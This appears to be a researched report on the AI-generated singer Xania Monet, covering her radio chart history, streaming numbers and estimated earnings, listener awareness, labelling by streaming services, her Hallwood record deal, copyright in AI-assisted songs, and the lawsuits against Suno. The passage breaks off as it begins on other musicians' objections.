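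It is less certain when iHeart dropped the song. In his memo, Poleman mentions a message he had sent "a few weeks ago", so iHeart was already settling its position around the time Monet charted. That might help explain why the song never rose above No. 30. But SeatPick's busy day in mid-November suggests that if iHeart had dropped the song by then, other stations were making up for the lost plays.

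Poleman's guarantee that iHeart was "never playing AI music", quoted in Relevant's *iHeartRadio Bans All AI Music and DJs*, clearly excludes Monet. Murphy could dispute whether other parts of the pledge do. By November, Jones had explained on national television that Monet's voice came from software, so it is debatable whether Monet was still "pretending to be human". iHeart's chief creative officer, Rahul Sabnis, later gave a looser version of the pledge, which Radio Ink's *iHeart CCO Crunches the Numbers Behind 'Guaranteed Human'* reports as a promise that music on its stations will always have a human behind it, and Jones is clearly a human behind Monet's songs.

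iHeart justified the policy with its own consumer research, in which 90 percent of people said they wanted their media to come from real humans and 96 percent found the phrase "Guaranteed Human" appealing. These were answers to general questions from a company with a slogan to sell. They don't show how listeners reacted to "How Was I Supposed to Know?" when it came on between two songs by human singers.

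### What has changed since?

It is unclear whether any AI act has since gone above No. 30 on an American radio chart. AI-generated music has gone further on other charts. Stereogum reported in August 2026 that "Rubberz", an AI-generated song by the rapper Fenix Flexin, had entered the Hot 100. Radio play counts toward the Hot 100, but a song can get there through streams, so this doesn't show whether "Rubberz" passed No. 30 on a radio chart.

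The DJ Josh Fawaz had a bigger success in Australia, where his cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" reached No. 2 on the national singles chart. TechRepublic's *ARIA Bans Fully AI-Generated Songs From Australian Music Charts* says the cover used AI-generated vocals and drums and had significant radio exposure. Fawaz performs under his own name, so he isn't an AI artist in the way Monet is, but his hit shows that a song with a generated voice can do much better on the radio than hers did.

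Billboard changed its formulas in January 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI. It cited growing streaming revenue and changes in how people listen, according to Hypebeast's *Billboard Changes Chart Rules to Give Paid Streaming More Power* (2025). On the mixed song charts, a sale now equals 100 paid streams, down from 125, or 250 ad-supported streams, down from 375. The radio audience needed for one unit fell from 800 to 700. The imaginary song that had 3,500 units under the old rates would now have about 4,214, and the share from its thousand downloads would drop from 29 to 24 percent. The changes make it slightly harder for a small group of buyers to push a song up a mixed chart, but they don't affect the sales and airplay charts.

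Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* suggests barring AI songs, giving them their own charts or at least labeling them. Billboard seems to have moved toward the mildest option, labeling. On 25 August 2026 it announced new tools for identifying AI music. Luminate's platform can now flag AI songs and artists, and RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* says labels visible to its customers were due later in the year. Billboard doesn't appear to have barred AI songs from its charts, but a reliable way to identify them would make a ban much easier to enforce.

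The major record companies want to go further. In July 2026 they joined several independent labels and distributors in proposing that charts accept AI-assisted songs but not fully AI-generated ones, according to Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026). ArtistDirect lists three conditions: a licensed AI tool, a song made mainly by a human, and no manipulation of streams. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" would have difficulty meeting the first two. Jones made it with a version of Suno that the major labels were suing over, and although she wrote every word, software generated the vocals and music.

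Australia already has a rule of this kind. DW's *Australia's music chart bars fully AI-generated music* (2026) reports that the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) excludes wholly AI-generated tracks from the chart dated 31 August 2026 onward. ARIA can remove a song from past and future charts and ask for a No. 1 award back, though artists may dispute its decision (ARIA, 2026). According to RouteNote, ARIA's example of an ineligible track is one with an AI-generated lead vocal. By that standard, Monet's best-known song would be ineligible in Australia regardless of its sales or radio play.

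## How many people listen, do they know she is AI, and what has it earned?

That Eric Alper's *Global Music Streams Hit 5.1 Trillion In 2025* reports that Luminate counted 125 million streams of Monet's music worldwide in 2025. This is the best single measure of her audience's size, since chart positions only rank her songs against others. At the rates streaming services usually pay, those streams would bring in roughly $250,000 to $500,000, several times the $52,000 that news reports have repeated. It is much harder to say how many listeners knew that the singer was AI.

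### Streams

A stream is one play of a song on a service such as Spotify or Apple Music, usually for at least 30 seconds. Someone who plays "How Was I Supposed to Know?" every morning for a month adds about 30 streams. Monet's published totals seem to come from Luminate, but they cover different places and periods.

| Period | Streams | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| July to mid-September 2025 | 9.8 million | United States |
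| July to about a week later | 17 million | Apparently United States |
| July to about the end of October 2025 | 44.4 million | United States, official streams |
| All of 2025 | 125 million | Worldwide, audio only |

Toolmint's *Talisha Jones (the AI artist "Xania Monet")*, an online directory entry, gives only the first of these figures, which was out of date within days. When Billboard reported 17 million streams, it said the total had nearly doubled in a week. More than 7 million streams therefore came in that week, which was probably when Billboard broke the news of the record deal.

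Over the next five or six weeks, Monet's songs got another 27 million US streams, or about 5 million a week. Curiosity about the deal can't easily explain why people were still playing them that often in October, although Monet kept appearing in the news.

The 125 million total includes listeners outside the United States and may leave out video plays that the 44.4 million total includes, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show what happened in November and December. The larger total also ends before the second album came out. Luminate's 2025 total appears to be the latest that covers all services, so it is unclear how well that album did or whether the awards in November 2026 brought listeners back.

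Monet's 125 million streams were a lot for an AI act. In 2025, Breaking Rust had about 72.8 million, Cain Walker 48.1 million, Enlly Blue 34.8 million and Juno Skye 15.5 million. Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* says Monet was the only one of the AI acts it discusses to reach the 97th percentile of US artists, meaning she did better than about 97 percent of them.

That ranking makes her seem a little more popular than she is, because most artists on streaming services have almost no audience. In 2025, 88 percent of all tracks had 1,000 streams or fewer, according to Luminate, while the 44 or so that Jones had released by then averaged about 2.8 million. Famous singers are all in the top 3 percent too, and most of them rank far above Monet. AP (2026) reported 5.1 trillion streams worldwide in 2025, so about one in every 41,000 was of a Monet song.

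### Listeners

An artist's monthly listeners on Spotify are the accounts that have played the artist at least once in the past 28 days. Reports from autumn 2025 differ widely on how many Monet had. *AI music is charting weekly as Billboard claims trend is "quickly accelerating"* gives close to 500,000, while The Needle Drop's *AI 'artist' Xania Monet debuts on multiple Billboard charts* gives 1.2 million. Both reports appeared after the song entered the radio chart.

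The higher number is easier to believe. SeatPick, the ticketing platform that also counted Monet's radio plays, put her average at 1,012,957 monthly listeners in a ranking that The AI Musicpreneur published. The lower number may date from September, since writers often copy listener counts from older articles.

A million accounts is only part of the audience. SeatPick counted 18.4 million Spotify streams for Monet. If that dates from about the same time as the 44.4 million US streams, most of her streams came from other services, such as Apple Music and YouTube. The lyric video for "How Was I Supposed to Know?" had more than 5 million views, according to the Daily Dot. Her total audience in a good month was probably well over a million people, though that includes anyone who played one song out of curiosity and never came back.

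### Where the $52,000 comes from

Streaming services generally divide a share of their subscription and advertising income among recordings according to how much each was played. A play by a paying subscriber in the United States therefore brings in more than one by a free user. Services don't pay a fixed price per play, so "per stream" rates are averages calculated afterward.

Complex wrote in autumn 2025 that Monet's 44.4 million US streams equated to over $52,000 "in a couple of months". 92Q's *AI Artist Makes Billboard History & Sparks Debate About R&B's Future* puts the same two numbers together and credits Billboard. Dividing the money by the streams shows that they don't fit:

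- $52,000 ÷ 44.4 million streams = $1.17 per thousand
- $52,000 ÷ 17 million streams = $3.06 per thousand

SeatPick's figures for Spotify work out to $3.48 per thousand streams, and other estimates use $4. The first result is about a third of these rates, while the second is close to them. The dates also support the 17 million figure, because Monet's songs had been out for about two months when Billboard reported that total and almost four when it reported 44.4 million. Billboard's estimate almost certainly covers the period up to September, and later reports paired it with a newer stream count. At $3.06 per thousand, 44.4 million streams would have been worth about $136,000.

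SeatPick estimated that Monet had earned £50,021, or about $64,000, from Spotify alone, according to MusicRadar's *Meet the AI 'artist' that's earning four times the average wage*. That put her third among AI acts, behind Blow Records at about $158,000 and Biscuit Beats at about $87,000. So Spotify alone had probably generated more than $52,000 for her by then.

The range of $250,000 to $500,000 for 2025 assumes that the 125 million streams earned $2 to $4 per thousand. The lower rate allows for free accounts and countries where subscriptions are cheap. The estimate is rough, but $52,000 would mean about 42 cents per thousand streams, which is far too low.

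Downloads and YouTube advertising add some income. Radio adds less than one might think, because American stations pay a song's writers and publishers but not the performers or owners of the recording.

Jones's own earnings are a separate figure. A distributor, a record company and a manager may each take a share before she gets hers, and how much depends on her contracts. But she had hardly any recording costs to pay back, which is unusual for a singer with two albums. Streaming income looks small beside the reported bids for the project. At $3.06 per thousand, it would take about 980 million streams to generate $3 million.

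### Kapwing's $6.1 million

In July 2026, Kapwing, which sells AI-powered video editing software, published estimates of AI acts' career earnings. Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* reported that the top ten had made $6.1 million across Spotify and YouTube.

The $6.1 million is the sum of two top-ten lists. The ten biggest earners on Spotify made an estimated $2.38 million and the ten biggest on YouTube an estimated $3.70 million, a split that Bandwagon's *AI artists have earned an estimated US$6.1 million on Spotify & YouTube* also reports. Different acts lead the two lists, so the total covers more than ten artists, and possibly as many as twenty.

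Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* explains the method. The company took a list of popular acts from AiMCharts, a database of AI music, and looked up their lifetime totals on Songstats, which tracks artists' statistics. It then multiplied Spotify streams by $0.004 and YouTube views by $2.12 per thousand:

- Spotify: 595 million streams × $0.004 = $2.38 million
- YouTube: about 1.75 billion views × $2.12 per thousand = about $3.7 million

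These are estimates of revenue from two services, not records of payments. YouTube's rates vary a lot between channels, and some videos carry no advertising. The calculation also counts every play as genuine, although Kapwing quotes two researchers who found the growth of one act, Masters of Prophecy, suspicious. That channel went from fewer than 300 subscribers to more than 100,000 in a day without posting anything new.

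A bigger problem is that it is unclear who counts as an AI artist. Cherry 葵 Nightcore accounts for about $2 million, a third of the $6.1 million total, but says she makes her remixes with ordinary music software. Kapwing suggests she may be on the list because the tracks she remixes contain AI. It also admits it doesn't know why AiMCharts lists Don Bnnr, the producer it ranks first for playlist reach. Kapwing has an interest in showing that AI content pays, because its customers use AI to make videos.

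Monet's Spotify earnings by July 2026 should be between about $74,000 and $380,800. Kapwing's written findings give no figure for her, but its ranking puts Enlly Blue first on Spotify, with 95.2 million streams and an estimated $380,800, so Monet must have earned less. The lower figure comes from SeatPick's count of 18.4 million streams for Monet in autumn 2025, valued at Kapwing's rate. Fifteen acts had passed $100,000 on Spotify, which takes 25 million streams. Monet was very likely one of them, and Paste names her among the big earners.

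AI acts can overtake each other quickly. Enlly Blue had barely a quarter of Monet's streams across all services in 2025, but ranked ahead of her on Spotify seven months later.

Kapwing credits Monet with 420 chart entries, the fourth most of any AI act. These entries are on charts that Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer, YouTube Music and Amazon Music run, so they aren't comparable with her handful of Billboard entries.

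### Monet and the mass of AI uploads

Most AI music attracts far less attention than Monet's. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days, they make up more than half of all the new music it receives. At that rate, Deezer receives about as many AI tracks every minute as Monet has in her whole collection, which is about 65.

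The number of AI-generated tracks delivered to Deezer each day has risen quickly. In November 2025, Deezer (2025) reported just over 50,000 a day, or 34 percent of deliveries. Yet AI-generated music accounts for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on the service, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

Streaming fraud usually means using software to play songs over and over so that whoever uploaded them collects royalties. A single track with millions of unexplained plays would attract attention, so it is safer to spread the plays across thousands of tracks, which are almost free to make with a generator. When Deezer detects fake plays, it leaves them out of its royalty payments. If AI tracks have 2 percent of streams and 85 percent of those are fake, real people's plays of AI music make up about 0.3 percent of all Deezer streams.

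Deezer's percentage covers tens of millions of tracks, so it isn't evidence about any one act. Nobody appears to have shown that Monet's streams are fraudulent. Her success also looks quite different from the usual fraud. She has a small number of songs and one clear hit, and people have paid for downloads or written letters to the singer. A few fake plays would be hard to rule out for almost any popular artist, but they wouldn't explain the paid downloads or the letters.

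### Do listeners know?

Some of Monet's fans thought she was real, judging by the letters that King mentioned on *CBS Mornings*, but the letters don't show how common this belief was.

The dates of the streams give a rough idea of how many listeners knew Monet was AI. Until mid-September 2025, someone who found the song on TikTok had little to go on except a realistic picture and a voice. By then Monet had 9.8 million of her 44.4 million US streams. The other 34.6 million, or 78 percent, came after the press had begun calling her an AI artist, and many of those listeners must have known. But plenty of people play a song without reading anything about the singer. Monet's publicity was open about her being AI, if a little coy. A press release that France quotes praised her "human-like delivery".

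Listeners who haven't read about Monet probably can't tell by listening that she is AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, including the United States, for Deezer from 6 to 10 October 2025. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97 percent couldn't tell the difference.

Only 3 percent of the people in the survey passed. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, someone who tossed a coin for each song would pass 12.5 percent of the time. People may have done worse than that because they leaned toward calling everything human, or because the scoring counted "don't know" as a failure. Either way, the 97 percent failure rate doesn't mean that people are wrong about 97 percent of songs. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells its detection technology to other companies.

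The test also used unfamiliar songs, and someone who suspects Monet is AI can search for her name. The test is therefore better evidence about people who hear one of her ballads on the radio or in a playlist than about people who look her up.

Many people may already have AI music in their playlists. Deezer (2026) found AI tracks in the playlists of 43 percent of users who switched to Deezer from other services. The figure includes users with only one AI track, and people who choose Deezer may not be typical. It also doesn't show whether these users knew the tracks were AI.

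DW notes that the popularity of such songs makes listeners look more welcoming than they are. In the Ipsos survey, 80 percent of people wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, and 45 percent of streaming users wanted to filter it out. A separate American survey by Luminate found that 45 percent were uncomfortable with AI creating original compositions, and only a quarter to a third were comfortable with it creating various parts of a song. Even among 13-to-17-year-olds, one of the more relaxed groups, only 37 percent were comfortable with AI-written lyrics. Lyrics are the one part of a Monet song that Jones says she writes without AI.

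These answers don't necessarily conflict with 125 million streams. Some people who dislike the idea may have played the songs without knowing Monet is AI, and others may have known and liked them anyway. Her listeners could also come from the minority who don't mind.

### Labels on streaming services

When Monet's songs first became popular, Deezer was unusual in labeling AI music. It has tagged albums since June 2025 and keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Its detector recognizes music made with Suno, so Monet's albums should carry the tag. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let users switch AI music off completely, which would remove Monet from their search results.

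Spotify labels the performer instead of the music. Earlier in 2026 it introduced "Verified by Spotify", a badge for human artists that AI personas can't get, according to CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in*. In August it announced a second badge, "AI Persona", for profiles that look like a real person's but aren't. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) says the badge appears on profiles, in search results and beside tracks in playlists.

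Artists can declare themselves AI personas, but Spotify also reviews profiles, starting with those that have larger audiences. It looks for "photorealistic AI-generated identities" in an artist's name and pictures. Anyone who taps the badge can see whether the artist or Spotify made the identification. Artists can appeal if they think Spotify has made a mistake (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*).

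Monet fits the description almost perfectly, but it is unclear whether her profile carries the badge. If it does, her audience could be considerably affected, because Spotify leaves AI personas out of its recommendations by default. New listeners would mostly have to look for her, and would then see the badge. Jones could avoid it by releasing the same recordings under her own name and photograph. Spotify relies on "AI Credits", which artists fill in voluntarily, for information about how a song was made.

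Apple Music's labels would be harder for Jones to avoid. Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency* reports that Apple Music is introducing them for music in which AI played a material role, and an AI-generated lead vocal surely qualifies. Tidal may have gone further. iMusician's *Tidal Bans All Fully AI-Generated Music, Aims to Delete 27M Tracks* reports a complete ban, but whether it covers Monet could depend on how Tidal treats songs with human-written lyrics.

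Radio listeners don't see these labels, so they will learn that the singer of "How Was I Supposed to Know?" is AI only if the presenter mentions it.

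## What did the record deal cover, and who owns the songs?

Hallwood Media signed Jones in September 2025 in what Billboard called a multimillion-dollar deal. Neither side has published the contract, so only its rough price and terms are known. Jones almost certainly owns her lyrics. The melody and the singing probably belong to nobody under the US Copyright Office's current approach, although a pending court case could change that.

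### The bidding

Monet's audience was growing quickly when the labels became interested. She got 5.4 million US streams in a single week, more than half her total by mid-September, according to Luminate data in WindPress' *AI R&B artist Xania Monet signs multimillion-dollar deal after chart surge*.

Taylor, relaying Billboard's first report, wrote that bids reached $3 million before Hallwood closed a "multimillion-dollar" deal, but gave no exact price for the signed contract. Some later writers reported the top bid as the deal's price. The Decoder described a "$3 million record deal", and so did NYU JIPEL, the New York University law journal, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*. Ranade was more careful and wrote "up to $3 million".

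The shorthand may be right, since the highest bidder often wins, but Jones could also have taken a smaller offer with better terms. In *What happens when an AI-generated artist gets a record deal?*, an article for The Verge, Welle (2025) called the final payout unclear. Murphy referred Welle's questions about the contract to Hallwood, which didn't answer them.

Even an exact price wouldn't show how much Jones received. Record companies usually pay an advance and recover it from the artist's royalties. The total in a headline can also include marketing money or payments for later albums that the label may never order.

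The major labels were suing Suno, which gave them an obvious reason to stay away. Paying millions for a Suno-made act would have been awkward given their claim that Suno had built its business on stolen music. The Decoder says the majors' subsidiaries held back from making offers, while WindPress says they hesitated but one major still bid. Billboard says some of the majors "ultimately backed away", which fits both accounts best. Murphy told Welle that companies lost interest after learning that Jones had used Suno.

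Hallwood had already signed a Suno user, imoliver, in a deal it announced on 24 July 2025. Radio X describes the deal as the first between a label and an AI music creator. Imoliver is Oliver McCann, a visual designer who doesn't sing or play an instrument. According to TechRound, he often makes up to 100 variations of a song before choosing one. His song "Stone" had more than 3 million streams on Suno's platform, but Music Business Worldwide's *One of Suno's latest investors will be of particular interest* found only about 13,500 plays after Hallwood released it elsewhere. Hallwood must have seen Monet as less risky, since she already had listeners on ordinary streaming services.

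The investor in that headline is Hallwood, which put money into Suno in November 2025, so its deals with Suno users also advertise a company it partly owns. By then Hallwood had already signed a third Suno-made act, Bleeding Verse, whose anonymous creator announced the deal on 7 October, according to AI Musicpreneur.

### Did Jones keep the rights to her lyrics?

Jones probably kept the rights to her compositions out of the record deal, though the evidence is indirect. Record companies deal in recordings, while music publishers deal in compositions, meaning the words and tune of a song. Billboard's sources said Monet's side was looking separately for a publishing partner while it met the labels, so the recording deal under discussion presumably left publishing out. Jones could have changed her mind before she signed.

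Even if Jones kept the rights to her lyrics, Hallwood could use them. Every copy of the recording reproduces the lyrics, so the company needs at least her permission, which a record contract normally includes.

Murphy has since founded a label, dai + drm, in a joint venture with the distributor Create Music Group. AI Musicpreneur reports that the label's songwriters keep a share of both the recordings and the publishing. This suggests the terms he now favors, but he may not have got similar terms from Hallwood.

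### One song taken apart

US copyright law treats "How Was I Supposed to Know?" as two works: the composition and the sound recording, which is the performance that listeners hear. For most songs, both are entirely human work, but here Jones wrote the lyrics and Suno generated nearly everything else.

The U.S. Copyright Office explained how it treats works that combine human and AI contributions in a January 2025 report. An author who uses AI as an "assistive tool" keeps her copyright, but there is no copyright where "expressive elements are determined by a machine". The Office decides case by case which applies.

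In its report, the Office regards a prompt as a set of ideas or instructions, with the program determining how they are carried out. Repeated prompting doesn't change this in the Office's view, because it gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any one of them. Jones does much the same when she reruns Suno on an unchanged poem.

Another part of the report helps Jones. If someone puts her own creative work into a generator and it is still recognizable in the output, she keeps her copyright in that part. This applies almost perfectly to Jones, whose poem comes out of Suno as sung words.

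| Part of the song | Who made it | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Jones | Copyright |
| Melody and chords | Suno, unless Jones supplied a tune | Probably no copyright |
| Arrangement | Suno | Probably no copyright |
| Singing and recorded sound | Suno | Probably no copyright |
| Choice of the best version | Jones | Probably too little on its own |
| Edits or added instruments | Jones or a musician, if there are any | Copyright in the human work only |

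The last row may not be empty, since Billboard reports that Murphy says Jones combined Suno's output with "other live elements". This gives some support to the claim in Radio Facts that she added live instruments. Copyright would protect a guitarist's playing, but that protection wouldn't extend to the generated voice on the same recording.

Murphy also told Welle about a Suno template that "you put on your voice", but didn't say whether Jones sang anything. If she sang a tune into Suno and the finished melody follows it, she has a good claim to that melody. In her demonstration on CBS, however, she pasted in text, which suggests she didn't sing the tunes.

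Welle found that Apple Music credits Monet with the vocals, engineering and production, and Jones with the lyrics. Credits don't decide who owns a song, but in a dispute Jones would have to explain why they name a fictional character for work she claims as her own.

In September 2025, Welle found no copyright registration under Monet's or Jones's name. Jones owns the copyright in a lyric as soon as she writes it down, but she would have to register it before suing anyone in the United States for copying it. She would have to disclose any AI-generated parts in her application and exclude them from the claim. The U.S. Copyright Office told Welle that it had registered over a thousand works on these terms.

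Jones can object if someone re-uploads a whole track, because that copies her lyrics along with the generated singing. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, warned in Welle's article that the seller of unprotected music may be unable to stop someone from using it in a commercial. For a Monet song, that risk mainly applies to an instrumental version or to the same tune with new words.

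### What the courts have said

The most famous case on human authorship doesn't settle Jones's position. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that his program had made without him, naming the program as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

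That left the lower court's ruling in place without making it a Supreme Court precedent. The justices could still consider human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). Thaler's case was about a work with no human contribution, and Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* notes that it left open how much a person must add for a work to qualify for copyright.

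Jason Allen's case, in a federal court in Colorado, is much closer to Jones's. Allen used more than 600 prompts to refine a picture in the image generator Midjourney, and it won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains his argument that so much prompting is creative work and that a generator is a tool like a camera. He relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that a photograph can have an author. The photographer in that case had posed his sitter, Oscar Wilde, and arranged the costume and lighting, so he had decided much of what the picture would show before he took it, while a prompt leaves far more undecided.

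In *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office asked the judge to uphold its refusal. The Office holds that applicants must limit their claims to their own contributions, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision by the end of September 2026. The case was still open when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July, and there doesn't seem to have been a ruling since.

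A win for Allen wouldn't automatically give Jones copyright in her melodies. She would still have to show that she had shaped them, and six phrases such as "light guitar" are much less input than Allen's 600 prompts. If Allen loses, her lyrics will still have copyright protection.

### What can a label buy?

A company can sell music without owning a copyright in it, but others may then be able to sell the same music. Madigan expects buyers who know copyright law to ask why they should pay for music they could use for free.

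According to Billboard, Suno told users of its paid plans that they "own the songs" and can still use them commercially after they cancel. Monet's side relied on this in meetings with labels. The terms let Jones and Hallwood sell the recordings without Suno claiming them. But Suno can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist, and its terms don't bind a stranger who copies the instrumental.

Hallwood could also buy the right to use Monet's name. Trademark law can stop a rival from releasing songs as Xania Monet, regardless of how the original songs were made. Monet's face is harder to protect, because an AI-generated portrait raises the same authorship problem as an AI-generated voice.

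Jones's future work may be worth more than either. A contract can require her to deliver new songs only to Hallwood, help promote them and share control of Monet's social media accounts. These obligations would apply whether or not the recordings had copyright. Competitors with the same Suno subscription still wouldn't have her poems. Her plan to work with human producers would also help, since any melodies they wrote would have ordinary copyright.

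Lawyers who have written about the deal mostly agree about the lyrics but disagree about how hard the other copyright questions are. Keith Kupferschmid, who heads the Copyright Alliance, told Welle that copyright covers what a human did and nothing that an AI did. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown University, was less certain, telling Billboard that how much human work it takes to protect an entire song is a question "without a clear answer". Kupferschmid's rule works well when someone pastes a poem into an AI tool that generates the tune, but García's doubt matters more when someone has cut, rearranged and played over a generated recording.

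Walker (2026), in *The Sound of AI*, calls Monet "a fully AI-generated artist". That reasonably describes the character but omits the lyrics, the part of the songs with the strongest legal protection.

Ranade, who writes about Canadian law, argues that when copyright is uncertain, a deal serves less to transfer property than to allocate risk. For example, a contract could say who bears the loss if streaming services remove the songs. Nathaniel Bach, a litigator at Manatt, thinks labels are paying for publicity (Manatt, *Nathaniel Bach Quoted in Billboard on AI Artists*). This is plausible for Hallwood, which became known well outside the music business through Monet. But publicity alone seems a poor return on several million dollars, so Hallwood probably also expected more hits.

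### The lawsuits against Suno

The major labels say Suno broke the law in building the models that made Monet's songs. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts in June 2024. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the labels named only 560 recordings at first because Suno wouldn't disclose what it had trained on.

Suno admits that it trained on millions of recordings but says this was fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copier made something different and whether the copying harmed the market for the original.

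The labels argue that a flood of AI songs can damage the market for human music even if no AI song copies a particular recording, a theory of harm called market dilution. Their second complaint cites Deezer's count of AI uploads, but that count exaggerates the damage because hardly anyone plays most of those tracks. Monet, who has a real audience, may be a better example for the labels.

The labels have also accused Suno of getting around YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno objected that the labels were confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025). The distinction could decide the claim, because the statute bans bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. The judge let the claim into the case in August 2026, so Suno could lose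 on it even if it wins on fair use. Suno has since admitted taking training audio from YouTube with a download program, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, leaving the case and granting Suno a license. Warner's artists and songwriters can choose whether to let Suno use their names, voices and compositions, and Suno pays those who do. Universal and Sony have tried to see the settlement terms. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG* quotes a filing in which they say the agreement lets Suno train new models on Warner's recordings.

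The Warner deal was the first of the deals behind Suno's version 6. BMG and the French company Believe signed in August and September 2026, and Suno says it shares revenue from the new models with all three partners. In *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*, Boisvert (2026) presents the model as the first result of the Warner partnership.

Universal and Sony argue that Suno's version 6 is still unlawful because it was trained indirectly on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). They allege that Suno trained it on songs generated by older models, which had learned from copied recordings. Suno calls the claims flawed, but it has said that the training material included users' "creations". Monet's songs could be among them.

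The second suit, from September 2026, covers another 60,202 recordings. At the legal maximum of $150,000 each, the damages would exceed $9 billion. Courts reserve the maximum for deliberate infringement and can award far less.

Songwriters and publishers have also sued Suno. They own compositions, so their cases could continue even if Suno settled with every record label. Round Hill sued over more than 500 songs, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* (2026), and Reservoir sued over 1,050, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

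| Who sued | What the case is about | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, June 2024 | Training on recordings; YouTube downloads | Motions that could decide the case are due by 22 June 2027 |
| Warner, June 2024 | Training on recordings | Settled in November 2025, with a license |
| Universal and Sony, September 2026 | The same claims for 60,202 more recordings, and version 6 | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October; there seems to be no decision yet |
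| GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters | Copyright in songs | A Munich court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026 |
| Round Hill, August 2026 | Training on compositions | Early stages |
| Reservoir, October 2026 | Training on compositions | Early stages |
| Owners of Elvis Presley and Eminem music rights | Copyright infringement | Reported on 8 November 2026 |
| Jason Isbell, David Lowery, The Chicks and others | Use of artists' names and voices | Amended on 24 November 2026; continuing |

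In the American label cases, the experts' first reports are due in January 2027 (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026), so a ruling on fair use is unlikely before the second half of that year. In Germany, Suno disagrees with the Munich judgment and is considering an appeal (Schwarzkopp, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, 2026). Chen's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026) reported the Presley and Eminem suits.

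Isbell's case is different because it doesn't depend on copyright. The musicians say a license from a record company doesn't give Suno the right to use an artist's identity. They allege that version 6 still responds to their names in prompts. One test with the name of the late salsa bandleader Willie Colón produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Suno says its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of the music.

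The judge's refusal to dismiss the Suno class action is probably weaker evidence of the case's strength than Houghton (2026) suggests in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*. Suno had asked her to dismiss an earlier version of the complaint, which the new filing replaced, so she didn't need to decide who was right. The case also has little bearing on Monet so far, since the prompts Jones showed on television didn't name any singer.

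### What if Suno loses?

A ruling that Suno trained its models illegally wouldn't automatically make Monet's songs illegal. To win against Jones or Hallwood, a songwriter would generally have to show that a Monet song copied a protected part of an earlier song. Record companies would find it even harder to win, because US law allows people to imitate the sound of a recording as long as they don't reuse the recording itself. Nobody appears to have identified an earlier song that "How Was I Supposed to Know?" copies.

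The bigger danger is probably that companies would stop carrying the songs, though this is conjecture. Believe began blocking tracks from unlicensed generators, including Suno, in April 2026. It later agreed to accept songs made with version 6 of Suno, but that wouldn't help Monet's 2025 recordings. Universal and Sony have also sued DistroKid, which delivers independent artists' music to streaming services. Hypebot, the site that published Houghton's article, reported a wave of takedowns soon after Universal sued. If the labels beat Suno in court, other distributors could decide that older Suno songs aren't worth the risk.

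A settlement could have the opposite effect. Universal and Sony might accept money for Suno's past conduct and make no claim on songs already released, or they might demand a share of what those songs earn. Either would be easier than tracking down millions of Suno users.

Jones could cope with losing the recordings better than many Suno users because she would still own the words. She could run the same poems through a licensed model or hire a singer and a band, though Monet would sound different.

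## What do other musicians object to, and how do Jones and her manager answer?

Most of the musicians who have publicly objected to Xania Monet are R&B singers, whose records hers most resemble. Their best-supported complaint is that Suno trained its AI on other people's recordings without asking or paying them. The claim that Jones does none of the work is weaker, since she writes the lyrics. Many musicians also reasonably fear that AI will take their jobs, but Monet's own effect on their income looks very small.

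### "But you can't sing!"

The singer Kehlani was among the first to object. In a TikTok video after news of the Hallwood deal in September 2025, she said the person behind Monet was "doing none of the work". She seemed to accept that some people might use AI for a cover, but objected that it could now make an entire song, including the singing and the beat. She later deleted the video, but Complex's *Kehlani and SZA Blast AI Musician's $3 Million Record Deal* quotes her at length.

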